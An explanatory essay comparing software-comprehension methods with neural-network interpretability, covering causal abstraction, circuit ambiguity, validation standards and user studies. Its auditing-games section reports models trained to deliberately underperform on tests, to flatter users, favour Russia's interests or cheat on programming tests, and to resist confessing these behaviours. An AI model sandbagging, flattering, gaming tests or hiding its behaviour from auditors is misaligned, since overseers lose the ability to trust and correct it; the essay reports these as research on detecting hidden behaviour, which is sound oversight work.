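This gives a way to investigate why something wasn't done another way, the question about rationale that developers reported most often. In 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues trained many networks on modular addition. Some learned to add rotations, as described above, while others learned a clearly different algorithm, and fairly small changes to the architecture could change which one a network learned. The first network's solution was therefore partly a result of its settings, and nobody could have discovered this from its weights alone.

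Researchers can also vary the training data. In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of labelled images. The models learned to use the examples in a sequence when images of the same kind came in bursts, as a name does in a news story, but not when the kinds were spread evenly.

Researchers can also interfere with a mechanism as it forms. Angelica Chen and colleagues (2024) studied attention heads in BERT, an older language model, that link grammatically related words. When they discouraged this attention pattern throughout training, the model failed to acquire its usual grammatical abilities. Suppressing the pattern only briefly at the start improved the model. Removing the heads from a finished model could not have shown either effect.

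Repeating a leading model's full training would cost far too much, but repeating part of it may be affordable. Stella Biderman and colleagues repeated only the last 7% or 21% of training for Pythia models, replacing masculine pronouns in the data with feminine ones, and this reduced a measure of gender bias. Such a test can't change anything that became fixed earlier in training.

### Purpose or cause

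Researchers can use these records to explain how a part of a network came about. Whether they can also use them to explain what it is for depends on what counts as a purpose. The engineers had reasons for choosing the architecture, the data and the training goal, but none for the value of any particular weight, so Naur would have said they had no theory of the weights.

Biologists say that the heart is for pumping blood without supposing that anyone designed it. The philosopher Larry Wright proposed a definition in 1973 that allows this, under which a part has a function if it does something and is there because it does it. Continuing repeated text is plausibly a function of induction heads, because it reduces prediction error and training strengthens whatever reduces that error.

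The definition also excludes by-products such as the thumping noise a heart makes, since the heart isn't there because of the noise. In the modular addition network, the memorised answers lingered for thousands of passes while the rotations were taking over. Naomi Saphra argued in a 2023 essay that researchers who look only at a finished model may mistake such leftovers for useful parts, comparing them to creationists trying to explain animals without evolution. Developers ask whether something was intentional, accidental or a hack, and the rough counterpart for a network is whether training kept a part because of its effect or as a by-product. Experiments like Chen and colleagues' can answer that question.

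Still, a function in this sense is tied to the training error, which may differ from what the engineers wanted. If people rated flattering answers highly during training, a mechanism for flattery has a function just as much as an induction head does. This kind of function also gives no guidance for new situations. Naur's programmers could say how a part of their compiler should handle a language feature that nobody had planned for. Researchers can find out what an induction head does on an input unlike anything in the training data, but they can't learn from its history what it should do.

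## How can an explanation be tested, and does it help the person who uses it?

An explanation of a program or a neural network should be true and should help someone do their work. It can meet one requirement without the other; for example, a correct explanation may be too long for anyone to use. Researchers can test whether an explanation is true by checking it against the system, but to test whether it is useful, they have to watch someone use it.

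### Checking a sketch against the code

Engineers often draw a large program as a few boxes joined by arrows. In *Software Reflexion Models*, Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995) warned that such sketches are almost always inaccurate and built a tool to check them. The tool takes the engineer's sketch, a list of the calls in the code, and a mapping from functions or files to boxes.

Suppose an engineer believes that a shop's ordering code asks the pricing code for each price, and that the pricing code looks it up in the storage code. She maps the files to three boxes, and the tool compares her arrows with the actual calls:

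| Arrow | In her sketch | In the code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders → Pricing | yes | `take_order` calls `price_of` | convergence |
| Orders → Storage | no | `take_order` calls `save_row` | divergence |
| Pricing → Storage | yes | no calls | absence |

The missing call is probably the most interesting result. If the pricing code never calls the storage code, the prices must come from somewhere else, perhaps from a list that someone typed into the program.

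An expert on virtual memory, the part of an operating system that manages memory, tried the tool on NetBSD, a system of about 250,000 lines that he didn't know. He needed only seven lines to map the source files to the parts of his sketch, because one line could cover every file with "pager" in its name. The tool then compared the sketch with more than 15,000 calls. He had expected the pager to call the file system and not the reverse, but the tool found calls only from the file system to the pager. After studying unexpected calls like these, he concluded that the file system contained optimisations that relied on information from the pager. He worked through several versions of the comparison in an hour.

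An engineer at Microsoft used the tool for four weeks before restructuring Excel, and his mapping grew to almost 1,000 entries. Both men found the tool valuable, but these are case reports with no comparison group. The tool also checks only structure, so a call counts as a convergence even if it returns the wrong price or never runs.

### Checking an algorithm against a network

Causal abstraction tests an explanation of a neural network through interventions. Researchers propose an algorithm with named variables, map each variable to part of the network's activations, and make corresponding changes in the algorithm and the network. If the explanation is right, the two outputs should agree. A list of connections would be of little use for a dense network, because nearly every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

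The usual change is to copy a variable's value from a run on another input. This is activation patching, with the algorithm used to predict what the network's output should become. The score, called interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of these experiments in which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

The XOR counting network makes a convenient test. Here are three explanations of its neurons:

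- Counting: h1 is the number of ones and h2 is 1 if both inputs are 1. The output is h1 − 2 × h2.
- Logic: h1 means "at least one input is 1" and h2 means "both are". The output is 1 if h1 is true and h2 is false.
- Comparing: h1 means "the first input is larger" and h2 means "the second is larger". The output is 1 if either is true.

All three give the right answer on ordinary inputs. The table shows what happens when a researcher copies h1 from another run and leaves h2 unchanged.

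| Inputs | h1 copied from | Network | Counting | Logic | Comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The comparing explanation fails. It is right for only 10 of the 16 possible pairs of runs, even if the researcher reads every output above 0.5 as a yes and the rest as a no. On that reading, the logic and counting explanations are both right for all 16, so the researcher can tell them apart only by looking at the exact outputs.

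Šekrst and Geld use an example from a language model to show why interventions are a good standard for testing explanations. Researchers at Anthropic had concluded that Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin through an intermediate step, "Texas". When they replaced the Texas feature with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If their explanation had been wrong, the replacement would probably not have produced that answer.

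But a successful intervention may not show what a variable represents. Researchers using natural language autoencoders changed a description from "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized", and the model's choices changed accordingly. Šekrst and Geld point out that the altered state could be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or just a tendency towards certain outputs.

### When the mapping does the work

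In larger networks, researchers usually train the mapping to maximize the score. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, a mapping with no limit on its complexity can match any network to any algorithm, which can make the test meaningless.

This is roughly because different inputs usually produce different activations, so a sufficiently complicated mapping can identify the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variables itself. After the researcher changes a variable, the mapping can select an activation that makes the network give the required output. The network only needs to have different activations for different inputs and be able to produce each output.

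The team confirmed this on the indirect-object task. Language models with random weights, which can't do the task, scored 100%. As training went on, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the mapping carries some information. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade complexity against accuracy. Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear mappings. This assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, but there is evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways.

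An engineer could also cheat with a reflexion model by assigning functions to the boxes in her diagram one at a time until the arrows matched. But her mapping would be a list that a colleague could read and dispute. A trained non-linear mapping is harder to check because it is itself a network that needs explaining.

### Several explanations that pass

Limiting the mapping doesn't guarantee a single answer. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, it was small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, the neurons in each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways. The team also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might implement them. Both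 algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 different placements altogether.

The problem grew with network size, as the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 with two neurons in each hidden layer to 910,000 with five. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, which is mildly encouraging for language models because they learn many tasks. But the last few layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits.

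Some of this ambiguity probably comes from coarse tests. The counting and logic explanations look equally good until someone checks for an output of 2. Researchers can often settle such cases with an intervention that would have different results under each explanation.

Software has this ambiguity too, but usually in a milder form. Many programs compute XOR, and nobody can tell from the outputs which one is running. But a maintainer can read the source to see whether the program counts the true inputs (`count = a + b`) or only checks whether there are any (`any = a || b`). A network's weights similarly show that h1 adds the inputs, but no programmer chose between `count` and `any`, so the weights don't determine which description to use.

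Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that a network can have several explanations. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different things but predict the same results. Someone who only wants to predict or steer a network might likewise accept several explanations. That seems reasonable as long as the explanations agree on the inputs that matter for that purpose. But an auditor with two explanations that differ on rare inputs needs to know which is right.

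### Stricter tests of truth

One remedy is to check every step of an explanation. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver*, borrow from abstract interpretation, a theory in which a simplified version of a program tracks the original in less detail, for instance by following only the signs of its numbers. They require four things, each on nearly all inputs:

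1. Each step of the explanation, given the network's actual state, matches the corresponding layer.
2. The explanation still matches when its steps run in sequence from the start.
3. Replacing a single layer with the corresponding step leaves the network's output unchanged.
4. Replacing all the layers up to a given point does too.

Testing the steps of an explanation in sequence matters because errors can accumulate. If three steps each match the network on 95% of inputs, the whole chain could fail on as many as 15%. According to Palumbo and colleagues, the study of modular addition by Nanda and others tested individual steps but not the chain.

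They applied the requirements to a two-layer transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be made true, with 99.76% accuracy. Its first layer parses the formula into clauses, and the second tries possible values for up to five variables. They report evidence that this explanation meets the requirements. Several explanations might meet them, but one that reaches the right answer through the wrong intermediate steps should not.

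Another remedy is to collect enough evidence. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies the modest claim that a certain number of attention heads is enough to carry the answer. Heads count as enough if copying their outputs from another prompt makes the model prefer that prompt's answer more than 90% of the time. The original GPT-2 small needs three heads for the indirect-object task. Five models with the same architecture, trained from different random seeds, need two each, although all six are about 99% accurate.

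Researchers normally estimate such a success rate on a batch of prompts and treat the estimate as the true rate. When He and colleagues did this with claims that were wrong by half a percentage point, they accepted the false claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000. Their own method keeps running interventions until the evidence passes a threshold that limits the chance of accepting a false claim to 5%. Before testing seven newer models, they recorded 223 claims about them and how much testing they expected each one to need. The method confirmed 220 of the claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim.

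Showing that no smaller set of heads would do takes far more work. Ruling out every pair of heads in a model took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions. Confirming a claim shows which heads are enough to carry the answer, but not how the model computed it.

### Do two networks share an explanation?

If researchers could show that a large model works like a small one, they might only have to explain the small one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a test that doesn't require knowing the explanation. They make variants of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, since this shouldn't change how the network does the task. Then they ask whether a network's activations are more like those of its own variant or those of the other network. If the two networks share an explanation, each answer should come up about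 half the time:

score = 1 − |s/n − 1|

In each of n rounds, the test makes one comparison for each network, and s is the number of times the variant is closer. If the variant is closer half the time, s is n and the score is 1; if it is always closer, s is 2n and the score is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on six hand-written algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the numbers and two count them. The test used 100 variants of each algorithm, and networks that shared an algorithm scored high. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms, so the score also seems to reflect partial similarity.

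On the indirect-object task, pairs of models within the Pythia family scored 0.73 on average and pairs within the GPT-2 family scored 0.92, while pairs from different families averaged 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families, though a couple of the cross-family pairs scored unexpectedly high. Someone still has to find each model's circuit before using the method, so it saves only part of the work.

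### How to find out whether a tool helps

A typical comprehension experiment gives two groups of programmers the same tasks on the same code, one group with the new tool and the other with whatever programmers normally use. The researchers try to balance experience between the groups, then measure how long people take and how many answers they get right. The test of the trace viewer Extravis had this design. In a common variation, everyone works both with and without the tool, on different tasks and in different orders, so that a fast programmer can't distort the comparison.

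Controlling everything else in an experiment is difficult. Siegmund describes a 2010 experiment by Stefan Hanenberg on whether checking types before a program runs saves programmers time. Existing languages differ in many other ways, so he invented a language with two versions that differed only in whether they made this check. He also wrote a bare programming environment for it, so that no participant would benefit from already knowing a particular product. This design isolated the effect of type checking, but it is hard to know how far the result applies to professionals using real languages.

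Siegmund and a colleague counted 39 factors that can distort such experiments, including motivation and the fear of being judged. Testing every combination of these factors, with two levels of each factor and five people per combination, would require about 2.7 trillion participants. So researchers have to choose which factors to control, and reviewers disagree about the choice. Other teams could make up for this by repeating the work under different conditions, but only 8% of the papers in one survey described a replication.

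Many tools get much less testing than this. Seven developers tried Siegmund's own tool for 30 minutes, and she places that test in the category of "I showed it my friends and they liked it".

### Tools that worked and that nobody bought

A tool can do well in a test and still go unused. James Cordy worked at Legasys, a Canadian company that analysed more than 4.5 billion lines of code, mostly for banks and insurers and mostly to fix the year-2000 problem. Its largest client reported that the work went 40 times faster than it would have in-house. Yet after 2000, most companies of this kind could not find enough business to continue, which Cordy blamed on four things.

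The first was risk. Clients spent over 70% of their maintenance effort on testing, so they wanted to change as little code as possible. Expanding two-digit years to four digits would have changed more than 15% of the lines in a million-line mortgage system. A cruder fix, which guessed the century from the two digits, changed under 0.3%, and all of Legasys's clients preferred it.

Programmers also wanted results as source code. Graphs and diagrams didn't help them, because they couldn't make a fix in one. When executives asked their programmers about an automatic tool, the programmers, who didn't understand how it worked and worried about their jobs, reported that it wouldn't help. Finally, nobody had a budget for improving a system that already ran.

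Legasys did better when it presented each change as a suggestion that a programmer could accept or reject. It once proposed a mathematically elegant one-line date fix, and the clients showed its staff the simpler trick they were already using. Cordy stressed that this is one man's account of one industry. Still, an experiment that measured only time and correct answers would have missed all of these obstacles.

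### Auditing games

Interpretability's closest equivalent to a comprehension experiment is the auditing game. One team trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. In 2025 Jordan Taylor and colleagues ran such a game between two human teams. One trained some models to deliberately underperform on tests, and the other could not reliably tell them from normal models, even with access to the models' internals.

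People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore use an AI agent as the auditor. They trained copies of a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They made four versions for each behaviour, or 56 models in total, by combining two ways of teaching the behaviour (example conversations or documents describing it) with weaker or stronger training against confessing to it.

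The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It made ten guesses after a fixed amount of work and succeeded if any was right. It investigated every model 16 times in each of 13 conditions, for more than 11,000 investigations in all.

| Extra tool | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue plain text, with inputs from a helper model | 58.0% |
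| Making the model write the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the model's reply begins, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from an automatic tester | 30.9% |
| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. The five internal tools helped with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On those models, the tools averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models with the stronger training, they averaged nearly four points lower than chat alone.

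Results were more favourable in some individual cases. One model's answers were sceptical of AI regulation only when someone mentioned specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting with the model, in 8 with sparse autoencoder features, and in 14 with a model that answers questions about activations. It succeeded in 15 attempts with each of two tools that only prompt the model.

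Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal good evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent didn't use the tool, as in two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without a helper. Sometimes the tool misled the agent, since a model pushed towards honesty often admitted to faults it didn't have. And sometimes the agent had a useful clue but didn't form the right hypothesis from it. For a model that cheated on programming tests, for example, the features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

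Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concedes that the company's earlier tools, including sparse autoencoders, "don't speak for themselves". Plain-language descriptions might help. As described earlier, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with such descriptions were better at working out why a model misbehaved. According to *Anthropic's NLA Auditor Experiment*, a summary by the software vendor MindStudio, the agents succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the descriptions and under 3% without them, a large relative gain that still left them failing in most attempts.

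### What happens when people use the explanations?

Experiments with people have mostly tested older kinds of explanation. In 2021 Judy Borowski and colleagues tested feature visualisations, synthetic pictures that strongly activate part of an image-recognition network. Participants studied several of these pictures and then chose which of two new photographs would activate the same part more strongly. They were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. As a simple baseline, the team also had the same participants study ordinary photographs that activated the part, and their accuracy rose to 92%.

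In 2020 Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal measured how well people could predict a model's answers before and after seeing explanations of it. They tested five explanation methods on text and tables, and found clear evidence of a benefit in only a few cases. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones helped. Ratings of DIRTY's names did not predict this either, so researchers in both fields have good reason not to rely on users' opinions of what helps.

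### How much of the protocol has interpretability adopted?

Auditing games have the core of a software experiment: a task with a known answer, a baseline without the tool, and a count of correct results. In some ways they improve on it. Using agents, researchers can repeat a test thousands of times, whereas a software researcher might recruit 30 students. He and colleagues also registered their claims before testing them, though the claims were about whether explanations were true, not whether they were useful.

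The evidence still has large gaps. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent gets ten guesses, so the benchmark can't measure how often a tool would lead an auditor to suspect a harmless model. Taylor's game did include harmless models, and the auditors failed to tell them apart from the others. AuditBench's behaviours are also artificial, and Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may make them easier to find than behaviours that emerge on their own. Software experiments have a similar weakness when they use short programs with planted bugs.

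AuditBench's most obvious omission is a comparison across levels of expertise. Software researchers compare beginners with professionals because the same tool can help one group and not the other. AuditBench used a single, fairly small model as its auditor, so its results don't show whether a stronger agent, or a person with years of experience with the internal tools, would use them better.
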